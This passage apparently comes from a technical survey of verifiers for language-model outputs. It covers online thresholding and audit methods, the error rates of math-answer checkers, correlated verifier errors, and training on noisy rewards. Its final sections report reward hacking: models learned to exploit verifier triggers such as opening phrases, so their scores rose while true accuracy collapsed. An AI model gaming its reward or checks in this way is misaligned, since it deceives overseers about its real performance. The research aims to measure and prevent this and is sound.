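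Let η be the step size and q the probability that SSV would check a response in that zone, which is 1 between the thresholds. When a check finds an incorrect response, the acceptance threshold

- rises by η(1 − α)/q if the response scored above it, or
- falls by ηα/q if it did not.

When a check finds a correct response, the rejection threshold falls by η(1 − β)/q if the response scored below it and rises by ηβ/q otherwise. SSV also prevents the two thresholds from crossing.

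With a target of 0.15, the acceptance threshold stops drifting when 15% of incorrect responses score above it, because the upward steps then average 0.15 × 0.85, in units of η, and the downward steps average 0.85 × 0.15. Dividing by q makes each randomly checked response stand for the ones that SSV didn't check, as in the estimate of the mean residual.

Without the random checks, SSV's acceptance threshold could get stuck if the surrogate began to score nearly everything above it. SSV would then accept nearly everything and receive no verdicts, so the threshold would never move.

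Rare audits make the steps very uneven. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and a target of 0.15, one audited error raises the acceptance threshold by 0.05 × 0.85/0.1 = 0.425. A threshold of 0.8 would jump to 1.225, above every possible score. The threshold would then fall by an average of 0.0075 per incorrect response, so SSV would accept nothing without a check until about 30 more incorrect responses had brought it back to 1. With η = 0.005, the jump is about 0.04.

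### The finite-time limit

Kiyani and colleagues prove a limit that makes no assumptions about the stream, the model or the surrogate. After a fixed number of rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-accept rate is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where N is the number of incorrect responses so far and q is the smallest audit probability. The same limit applies to false rejects, with β in place of α and N counting correct responses.

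The first term comes from the limited range of the threshold. Once the threshold is above 1, no response scores above it, so it can only fall, and once it is below 0 it can only rise. Its upward and downward steps therefore almost cancel over a long run, which keeps the false-accept rate close to α. The other two terms account for the randomness in which responses get audited.

With η = 0.05, q = 0.1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.004, 0.094 and 0.001, so the false-accept rate could exceed its target by about 0.10. For a target of 0.15, the rate is only guaranteed to be at most about 0.25. Guaranteeing a rate within 0.02 of the target would take about 225,000 incorrect responses at the same audit rate. Reducing the step η to 0.005 avoids the large jumps and raises the possible excess only to 0.12.

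Like the guarantees for fixed thresholds, this limit holds on average across all kinds of prompts. Most accepted responses can still be wrong if few responses in the stream are correct.

### Sudoku puzzles and mathematics problems

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, and DeepSeek-Chat, the surrogate, estimated the probability that the digit was right. The reference verifier was a program that compared the digit with the puzzle's only solution. SSV used the same target for both error rates.

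| Method | Puzzles solved | Reference checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, target 0.01 | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, target 0.05 | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, target 0.10 | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, target 0.30 | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Surrogate only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a target of 0.01, SSV used 46% fewer checks than checking every move and solved almost as many puzzles. Tightening the target to 0.001 raised the number of checks to 3.31, but SSV solved no more puzzles.

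The other test used the MATH dataset. GPT-4o-mini wrote complete solutions, DeepSeek-Chat scored them, and GPT-4o served as the reference, comparing final answers with the known ones. On the hardest problems, level 5, SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 reference checks per problem, while checking every answer reached 63.5% with 2.8. SSV saved more reference checks on easier problems, where the surrogate's scores were farther from 0.5. The average distance was 0.467 at level 2 and 0.358 at level 5.

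Actual error rates were much closer to their targets than the theorem guarantees. With targets of 0.05, the final rates on MATH were between 0.043 and 0.053. However, Kiyani and colleagues used different step sizes (from 0.001 to 0.05) and starting thresholds for different levels and targets. A developer with a new stream may not know which settings will work.

The surrogate's Brier score on MATH (lower is better) was 0.089 at level 2 and 0.203 at level 5, but it beat the best constant score at level 5 and not at level 2. At level 2, 92.2% of the answers were correct, so giving every answer a score of 0.922 would have had a Brier score of 0.072. At level 5, 47.9% were correct, and the best constant score would have had a Brier score of 0.250. The surrogate did rank answers better at level 2, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.74 at level 5.

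The reported averages also imply that its scores understated the pass rate by about 7 percentage points on the easy problems (level 2) and about 4 on the hard ones (level 5). A correction measured on the easy problems would therefore be about 3 points too large on the hard ones.

### Choosing among several surrogates

A surrogate that works well on easy prompts may do badly once the stream gets harder. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends SSV to a pool of surrogates. Its algorithm, OMVV, picks one surrogate at random for each response and gradually favours those with a lower loss, which is a weighted sum of squared error and running cost. Squared error can be observed only when there is a reference verdict, so OMVV divides each observed error by the probability of observing it.

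OMVV gives each surrogate its own two thresholds and updates them by SSV's rule. It also adjusts each surrogate's score using the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with the one under review. Unlike SSV, OMVV uses random audits only to update the thresholds, so an accepted response stays accepted even if an audit shows that it is wrong.

OMVV's error guarantee has the same form as SSV's but is looser, because each surrogate receives only part of the stream. If two surrogates share the 10,000 incorrect responses equally, the allowance rises from 0.10 to 0.15 under the earlier settings. In return, Hajihashemi and Shen prove that OMVV's expected average loss approaches that of the best single surrogate in the pool, and that the difference shrinks as 1/√T.

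They tested OMVV with two small language models as surrogates, on streams that alternated between blocks of easy and hard problems. One surrogate cost 0.10 per response, the other cost 0.20, and a reference check cost 1. The target for both error rates was 0.20. The results on MATH were:

| Method | Problems solved | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
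| SSV, smaller surrogate | 67.8% | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| SSV, larger surrogate | 69.8% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| OMVV | 73.3% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

OMVV met both targets on all four datasets, while both SSV runs exceeded the false-accept target on all of them. SSV's theorem allows this because the streams were short. For example, the MATH test had 400 problems with five answers each. If 600 of those answers were incorrect, the theorem would allow, under the earlier settings, a false-accept rate about 0.47 above the target.

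On MATH, OMVV chose the smaller surrogate with probability 0.55 on easy problems and 0.19 on hard ones, so it adapted to difficulty. But the surrogates gave even incorrect answers an average raw score of 0.83 to 0.84, so agreement between answers may have mattered more than the choice of surrogate. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to the combined effect of choosing surrogates, adjusting scores and checking selectively, and the contribution of each is unclear.

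### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Kiyani and colleagues' theorem on SSV's error control covers only one moment fixed in advance, although they describe the control as uniform in time. If a developer reviews the stream repeatedly, the chance that the limit fails at some review can be much higher than δ.

One remedy is to divide δ among the reviews. With 52 weekly reviews, this raises the allowance at 10,000 incorrect responses from 0.10 to 0.14. To cover every round, the developer can use δ/(T(T + 1)) at round T, which sums to δ over all rounds. The allowance at round 20,000 is then 0.23 if half the responses are incorrect.

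Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, designed a method for this stronger requirement. Their example is a hospital whose contract requires that, at any time, at most 5% of an AI system's released answers have failed a rule-based check. The check is the reference, and the surrogate score is based on how often the model gives the same answer in five attempts. The method is useful only if the result of the check arrives after the answer is released, since otherwise the hospital could withhold every answer that fails.

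The method tests 15 possible acceptance thresholds at once by placing imaginary bets that each one is safe. Each threshold starts with a wealth of 1. Whenever a response would have been released at that threshold, its wealth is multiplied by

- 1 + λα if the response passes the check, or
- 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails,

where α is the allowed failure rate and λ is the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is α or more, wealth can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, which E-valuator also uses, the chance that it ever reaches a level K is then at most 1/K. The method treats a threshold as safe once its wealth is high enough, and uses the most permissive safe threshold.

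This can take a long time when the allowed failure rate is low. With δ = 0.05 and 15 thresholds, wealth has to reach 600. Under the paper's formula for λ, reaching that takes just over 100 passes in a row if the allowed failure rate is 20%, but about 2,300 if it is 5%. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data collected before deployment.

The basic version needs a verdict on every response, including withheld ones, because those provide evidence about thresholds looser than the ones in use. A variant audits responses at random and divides each audited result by the audit probability. Auditing 10% of responses can make the wait up to ten times as long.

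Once the method has certified a threshold, the failure rate among released responses stays below α plus a shrinking allowance at every moment, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Unlike SSV, the method requires assumptions about the stream: looser thresholds must have higher failure rates, and a safe threshold must stay safe. If the model may get worse, the developer has to restart the bets regularly, and Khosravi and Huo estimate that recovering from each restart takes 100 to 400 rounds.

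Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight question-answering benchmarks. In 480 simulated streams, the failure rate never exceeded the limit after the initial period. In the main comparison, which used limits from 5% to 25%, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers. Adaptive conformal inference, which moves a threshold to keep a long-run average on target, exceeded the limit at some point in every run of that comparison. This is consistent with its guarantee, which doesn't cover individual moments.

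The experiments also included 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the responses. The new method again never exceeded the limit, but in 9 of the 16 it released no answers. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the method as releasing answers in every setting.

### Deciding when to stop a search

Repeated checking also causes problems within a single task. A coding agent may keep writing programs until the surrogate gives one a high score, so wrong programs get many chances to pass. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) limits the chance of releasing anything on tasks that the agent can't solve.

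The method compares each score with a pool of high scores that wrong programs received in earlier tests. If k of the n scores in the pool are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). A small p-value increases a running product of evidence, and the method releases the current program when the product reaches 1/α. It needs no reference verdicts during the search.

The method was tested on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task. The surrogate was the share of 30 visible tests passed, and the reference was a set of 70 hidden tests. The pool contained 170 scores, 24 of which were perfect, so even a perfect score had a p-value of 25/171 = 0.146. At a limit of 10%, no single score could justify a release, but repeated high scores could. On one task, the agent wrote correct programs from its second attempt onwards, and the method released the seventh.

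With this limit, the method released nothing on the 30 tasks the agent never solved and released a program on 77% of the 148 it did solve. A simpler rule, which released a program once its scores were high and stable, did so on 23% of the unsolved tasks and 93% of the solved ones. Zero releases in 30 tasks is compatible with a true release rate as high as 9.5%, so the test only just supports the 10% limit.

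The guarantee assumes that, whatever has happened so far, an unsolvable task is no more likely to produce a high score than a random draw from the pool. An agent that keeps writing the same wrong program breaks this assumption. On one of the unsolved tasks, every program passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, and the evidence grew by a factor of about 1.185 each time. After ten attempts it had reached 5.5, and at that rate the method would have released a wrong program on the fourteenth. E-valuator's density ratio can allow for this repetition because it uses all the earlier scores.

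Cho and Sun also calculate how smaller violations raise the limit. If each p-value's distribution is off by at most ε and one step can multiply the evidence by at most M, the limit after T steps is α(1 + Mε)^T. With M = 2 and ε = 0.05, a 10% limit rises to 26% after ten steps.

### Which guarantees are averages

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
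| Foster and Vohra's forecaster | ECE of its own forecasts | As a long-run average | The outcome of every round |
| SSV and OMVV | False-accept and false-reject rates | For the average up to one fixed time, with an allowance | Random audits |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Failure rate among released responses | For the average up to every moment, with an allowance | Verdicts on all responses or random audits, and thresholds that stay safe |
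| Cho and Sun's method | Chance of a release on an unsolvable task | At every step of the task | A pool with enough high-scoring failures |

A limit on the running average failure rate can hold at every moment and still hide a burst of failures. After 10,000 released responses with a 2% failure rate, the next 300 could all fail and the average would still be only 4.9%. To notice such a burst, a developer has to look at recent audits separately. At a 5% audit rate, about 15 of those 300 failures would be audited.

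## Audits of verifiers in use: where their errors fall

Verifier errors tend to cluster in particular answer forms, tasks and prompts. One widely used checker, for example, makes no errors on unreduced fractions but rejects over a third of correct answers with stray spaces or punctuation. Sampling the same prompt many times therefore doesn't average the errors out, and an error rate measured on one mix of answers can be very different from the rate on another. When few responses are correct, a 1% error rate can inflate the estimated pass rate by half.

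### Four checkers of mathematics answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four rule-based checkers without needing anyone to judge their verdicts. Xin used 43 rules to rewrite 4,990 correct answers automatically, and collected 307,420 verdicts. Some rules keep an answer's meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning 1/3 into 12/36, and others change it, for example by adding 1 to a number. A checker is therefore certainly wrong if it rejects a rewrite with the same meaning or accepts one with a different meaning.

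Two of the checkers are settings of Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. The default setting reads LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. The string normaliser, from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies both answers and compares them as text. The cascade compares text, then numbers, then algebraic forms.

Xin counts a rejection as an error only if the checker is meant to handle that answer form. On this basis, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that keep the meaning. The paper describes these inputs as identical, but each checker's figure covers a different set of forms. Combining Xin's counts for all forms gives a comparison on the same 31,266 rewrites:

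| Checker | Accepted, intended forms only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string normaliser and the cascade are almost equal on this measure, but they fail differently. The cascade accepted every rewrite it judged and returned no verdict on the rest, usually because it couldn't parse them. A developer can see a missing verdict and send the response to another checker, whereas a wrong rejection looks like any other.

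The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A published benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that, according to Xin, papers almost never report.

False-reject rates also vary greatly by answer form. An asterisk marks forms outside the checker's intended use.

| Answer form | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | String normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra whitespace or punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
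| Sets and intervals | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Square roots | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |
| Unreduced fractions | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |

Xin concludes that whitespace and punctuation are the main source of error because they caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. That share depends on the test set, since half of the 31,266 rewrites involved whitespace or punctuation. The same setting rejected sets and intervals at just as high a rate, but the audit included only 634 of them. On problems whose answers are mostly intervals, the main source of error would be different.

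The audit also found a type of false accept that depends on the size of the correct answer. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. The overall rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of off-by-one cases in the test whose correct answer was 10,000 or more.

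### Error rates on model responses

Rule-based checkers also err mostly by rejecting correct answers when they grade responses written by models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on responses to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference after checking a sample against human judgements. When a checker accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of that model's correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest data set. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40%.

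Huang and colleagues also found that false rejects become more common as models get stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. A rule-based checker may therefore understate the improvement from one model to the next.

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from 58 studies. They report that learned verifiers lean towards accepting, though with exceptions:

| Verifier | Test | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
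|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| LLM verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak LLM judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak LLM judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |

If these rates held for a model with a true pass rate of 50%, its estimated pass rate would be 44.8% with the rule-based checker, 58.7% with the LLM verifier and 31.4% with the reward model.

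Software tests tend to accept incorrect programs because they leave cases untested. The original tests for the MBPP Python tasks accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong, so the larger set had errors too. Tests written by language models can instead reject correct programs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair faulty test suites were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

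### Why errors on one prompt don't average out

If a checker can't parse the format a model usually uses for the correct answer to a prompt, it will reject most of the model's correct responses to that prompt, and sampling 800 responses instead of 8 won't change this.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a simple model of shared errors. It describes repeated checks of one incorrect response, but the same algebra works for many incorrect responses to one prompt. Suppose each prompt has its own false-accept rate a, with an average of ā over prompts, and that verdicts on the same prompt are independent once a is fixed. The correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt is then

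ρ = Var(a)/(ā(1 − ā)).

For n incorrect responses to one prompt, the share that the surrogate accepts varies around ā with variance

ā(1 − ā) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. More responses give a better estimate of the prompt's own rate a, which may be far from ā. With ā = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviations are:

| Incorrect responses to the prompt | Shared errors | Independent errors |
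|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 points | 45.8 points |
| 8 | 28.5 points | 16.2 points |
| 64 | 25.6 points | 5.7 points |
| No limit | 25.1 points | 0 |

A set of n verdicts with pairwise correlation ρ contains as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Sampling more prompts helps because each new prompt has its own value of a. This makes the estimate of the average error more precise, but doesn't remove the error.

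Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated the correlation between a verifier's errors on responses to the same prompt, using 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics prompts. The estimate was 0.53, so eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing whitespace, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

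These figures may overstate how often verifier errors are shared. Xin acknowledges that some prompts are harder than others, which produces correlation even if errors on each prompt are independent. The paper also calculates errors from the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys, without using the human labels it reports elsewhere. It doesn't explain how this separates wrongly rejected answers from rightly rejected ones, so the correlation could partly reflect how often the model fails on the same prompt.

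*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests verifiers that language models write for agent tasks, has clearer evidence of shared errors. Depending on the model, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task, correct or not.

Clustering also affects which responses an audit should label. If the correlation within prompts is 0.53, then 1,000 labels on eight responses to each of 125 prompts give about as much information as 212 independent labels. Labelling one response to each of 1,000 prompts avoids this loss.

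### Checking the same response again

Repeated checks have the same problem. Han considers a system that releases a response only if every check accepts it. Half of all responses are correct, and every check accepts those. Each check also accepts 30% of the incorrect ones on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between checks. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of released responses would be wrong after five checks and 0.0006% after ten. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong after five and 1.8% after ten. The errors that survive several checks are mostly those that the verifier tends to miss, so each further check removes fewer of them.

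If the verifier always accepts a tenth of the incorrect responses, at most 91% of released responses in this example can be correct, however many checks there are. Extra checks can even lower the share of released responses that are correct when the verifier also rejects some correct ones. In another of Han's examples, that share peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty.

A developer can measure the correlation between a verifier's errors on repeated checks by having it check each of a set of known incorrect responses twice. If the verifier accepts 30% of them on a single check and 15.3% on both checks, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. If the checks were independent, both would accept only 9%. Han has tested the method only on simulated data.

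Judges built on different models can still make the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, so these judges seem to share specific mistakes.

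### A verifier for scientific software

Careful engineering can make error rates much lower. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for tasks in which an AI agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of existing scientific software. The verifier runs the agent's program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the original software's. It requires exact matches for categories, allows small differences in numbers and has special rules for shapes.

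Li and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that they adjusted the verifier's tolerances on 35,873 constructed cases, not that its scores are accurate probabilities. They then held the tolerances fixed and constructed 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, 400 with valid outputs and 800 with invalid ones.

| Type of output | Valid outputs rejected | Invalid outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0 of 376 | 2 of 752 |
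| Shapes | 6 of 24 | 1 of 48 |
| All | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 3 of 800 (0.4%) |

In all six false rejects, the agent's output divided a surface into a different mesh of small faces without changing its shape. Two of the three false accepts were circuit outputs that differed from the reference by one unit but stayed within the relative tolerance, as in Xin's off-by-one cases. The third was a slightly skewed shape.

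Two people also judged 200 of these cases without seeing the labels or the verifier's verdicts. Compared with their final judgements, the verifier wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. The labels assigned during construction differed from the human judgements in four of the 200 cases (2%). This disagreement rate is larger than the measured false-accept rate of 0.4%, so the 0.4% figure depends on trusting the constructed labels.

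### Why constructed cases don't give the error on a real stream

The people who build an audit choose how common each kind of case is. Shapes made up 6% of Li and colleagues' valid cases, and the verifier rejected a quarter of them. If shapes made up 30% of the valid outputs on a real stream, the overall false-reject rate would be 7.5% instead of 1.5%. The one-quarter figure is also uncertain, since 6 rejections out of 24 are compatible with a true rate from 10% to 47%.

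The constructed cases may also differ from the mistakes agents really make. Li and colleagues' invalid cases included wrong units, inconsistent fields and distorted shapes. But in the 2,781 attempts by Qwen3.8-Max that they examined, 1,591 programs gave the same output for different hidden inputs. Such failures may be easier for the verifier to catch than the constructed ones. A real program also has to match on every hidden input, about three per task, so a correct program fails if even one of its outputs is wrongly rejected.

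Constructed cases can also exaggerate errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, accepted 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a symbol or a stock opening phrase. Such responses are normally rare, although training can make them common.

Error rates also change with the model that writes the responses and the difficulty of the problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without access to the correct answers rejected 68% of incorrect responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter.

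Auditing real outputs avoids these problems, but the results can be misread. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of 177 counterexamples that models proposed to mathematical statements. Of the 101 that the verifiers accepted, 2 were invalid, and of the 76 that they rejected, 2 were valid. The 2 of 101 is the share of accepted outputs that are invalid, although the paper calls it a false-accept rate. False-accept and false-reject rates also depend on how many outputs the verifiers accept. If the verifiers accepted only 10% of outputs, and the shares of errors among accepted and rejected outputs stayed the same, they would reject about 19% of the valid counterexamples.

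*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of failed runs on five benchmarks, in which 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, including some caused by broken tasks. WebArena's answer matching wrongly failed the agent in 21.7% of its audited cases. The audit found no mistakes in 24 cases from WorkArena, whose checkers inspect the state of the software directly.

### When few responses are correct

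An error rate that looks small can be large compared with the pass rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of incorrect responses and rejects 1% of correct ones, and the true pass rate is 2%. It reports

0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198 + 0.0098 = 0.0296.

The absolute error is 0.0096, less than one percentage point, but the reported rate is 48% too high. Nearly half a point of false accepts for every point of true passes is enough to cause this, and false rejects are too few to cancel them. With the same error rates, other pass rates give:

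| True pass rate | Reported pass rate | Relative error | Accepted responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 10.8% | +8% | 92% |
| 2% | 2.96% | +48% | 67% |
| 1% | 1.98% | +98% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | +998% | 9% |

The ECE and the Brier score are 0.01 in every row, because both equal the disagreement rate for a 0/1 verifier. In general, for a true pass rate π,

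relative error = false-accept rate × (1 − π)/π − false-reject rate.

If the pass rate is 2% and the verifier rejects 1% of correct responses, its false-accept rate must be at most about 0.22% to keep the overestimate below 10%. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 1,330 incorrect responses with no false accepts.

Pass rates this low occur in practice. Li and colleagues tested eight models on 100 tasks that Qwen3.8-Max had failed three times. Seven solved between 2% and 6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 20%. With the 2% error rates from the human review, a model with a true pass rate of 2% would appear to solve 3.9%, and one with a true rate of 20% would appear to solve 21.2%, so a tenfold difference would appear to be 5.4-fold.

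The same arithmetic applies when a verifier is used to find rare errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that detect invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, one in every 6 to 10 citations that the best tools flag is invented. For the most aggressive tools, it is fewer than one in 35.

Adding the mean residual from a random audit would correct the pass rate in the 2% example, but reducing the margin of error to a tenth of the pass rate would take about 9,900 labels. Checking every accepted response would take only about 296 labels for 10,000 responses. Of those accepted responses, 198 are correct, so the corrected estimate is 1.98%. This works only because the verifier rejects few correct responses. With the 14% false-reject rate that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based checkers, the same procedure would give 1.72%, so the developer would also need to audit some of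 the rejected responses.

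## Training experiments: when the surrogate becomes the reward

A surrogate can be well calibrated before training and badly wrong afterwards. When a developer uses the surrogate's scores as rewards, training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the surrogate overrates, so the estimated pass rate tends to rise faster than the true one. In one experiment, the surrogate's average score rose to 0.615 while the true reward fell to 0.063. Random errors are much less dangerous than errors the model can learn to cause. Fresh labels on the model's current responses can prevent much of the damage.

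### Why training breaks an earlier calibration

Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90% of responses correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The model writes polished responses to easy prompts 75% of the time and to hard prompts 25% of the time, but within each group, polished and plain responses are equally likely to be correct. A surrogate scores polished responses 0.7 and plain ones 0.3. The share of polished responses that are correct is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and for plain ones it is 0.30. The surrogate's ECE is therefore zero, and its average score equals the pass rate, 0.5.

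If the developer trains on these scores, polished responses earn more than plain ones on every prompt. Once the model writes only polished responses, the average score is 0.7, but the pass rate is still 0.5. Polish no longer indicates an easy prompt, so the share of correct responses at a score of 0.7 has changed. The old ECE therefore no longer limits how far the average score can be from the pass rate.

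A simple model of training shows when this happens. Suppose training multiplies each response's probability by e^(λS), rescales the results to add up to 1, and increases λ over time. For the responses to one prompt, the average score then rises at the rate Var(S) and the pass rate at the rate Cov(S, Y), so the estimate rises faster than the true pass rate whenever Var(S) is larger than Cov(S, Y). The two rates are equal if the surrogate is calibrated on that prompt alone, and this kind of training preserves that calibration. An ordinary ECE can't test for calibration on each prompt because it pools the prompts. Real training also changes the probabilities of similar responses together, whatever their scores, so even calibration on every prompt may not last.

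### Fixed error rates slow learning or reverse it

The theory is simplest for a verifier that gives 0 or 1 and has fixed error rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves in this case. A correct response earns an average reward of one minus the false-reject rate, and an incorrect one earns the false-accept rate. The difference is Youden's index J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, and the share w of incorrect responses to a prompt changes as

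dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. The sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, the incorrect share shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if J is negative, the model gets worse until every response is wrong.

The judge from the section on evaluation studies accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, so J = 0.6. When half of the responses are correct, J/σ is 0.6/0.49 = 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. The model therefore learns at about 61% of the speed it would with a perfect verifier, but it reaches the same final result. False rejects also slow the late stages of training, when the incorrect share falls as 1/t instead of 1/t². Reducing that share tenfold then takes ten times as many steps, instead of about three times as many.

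Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards and found that accuracy improved when J was positive and declined when it was negative. With a limited training budget, though, slower improvement means lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 these runs ended at 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. More compute may not close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes tests on GSM8K in which the accuracy gap persisted even with many more responses per prompt.

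If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the reward. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction that makes it unbiased. For a 0/1 reward r, the unbiased version is

(r − false-accept rate)/J,

which is error-rate inversion applied to a single verdict. For the judge with J = 0.6, an accepted response gets 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Correct responses then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

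When J is positive, applying this correction before GRPO's usual normalisation has no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by its standard deviation removes the change of scale. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so there the correction multiplies the size of each update by 1/J. This matters mostly when J differs between prompts, because the correction then restores the balance between them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes a correction designed for both methods that first estimates how often the verifier flips a reward.

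### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to cause a random error, because nothing in the response predicts it. Many real errors depend on something in the response, such as its format or opening words, so the false-accept rate changes as the model changes. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at one moment.

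Consider a surrogate that accepts every correct response and any response that opens with a certain phrase. On a hard prompt, 0.1% of the model's responses are correct and 1% are wrong but open with the phrase. J starts high, at about 0.99. Rad and colleagues also prove that when several approaches earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If each kind of accepted response counts as one approach, the model ends up writing only wrong responses that open with the phrase. The estimated pass rate is then 100%, while the true pass rate and J are both zero.

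Gupta and Joshi cite controlled arithmetic experiments in which a model exploited flaws in its verifier. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", training ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for clean rewards. When it accepted any response that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study they cite, an LLM judge accepted generic opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:".

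Random errors can do comparatively little harm. One model in the same survey reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed, 3.8 points below its result with clean rewards. But another model collapsed with 30% reversed, even though the average J was then 0.4, which should slow learning but not make it fail.

Ordinary gaps in software tests are less dangerous than a reliable trigger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs with three model families on test suites that accept some wrong programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of them. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that inspecting the tests could have identified beforehand.

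Corrections for random noise also do somewhat worse when errors have structure. In a test from *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), noise correction gave 72.4% accuracy with symmetric random flips and 71.3% with two verifiers whose errors were correlated. The error rate among the selected responses rose from 8.4% to 10.9%.

### Seven degraded verifiers beside an exact one

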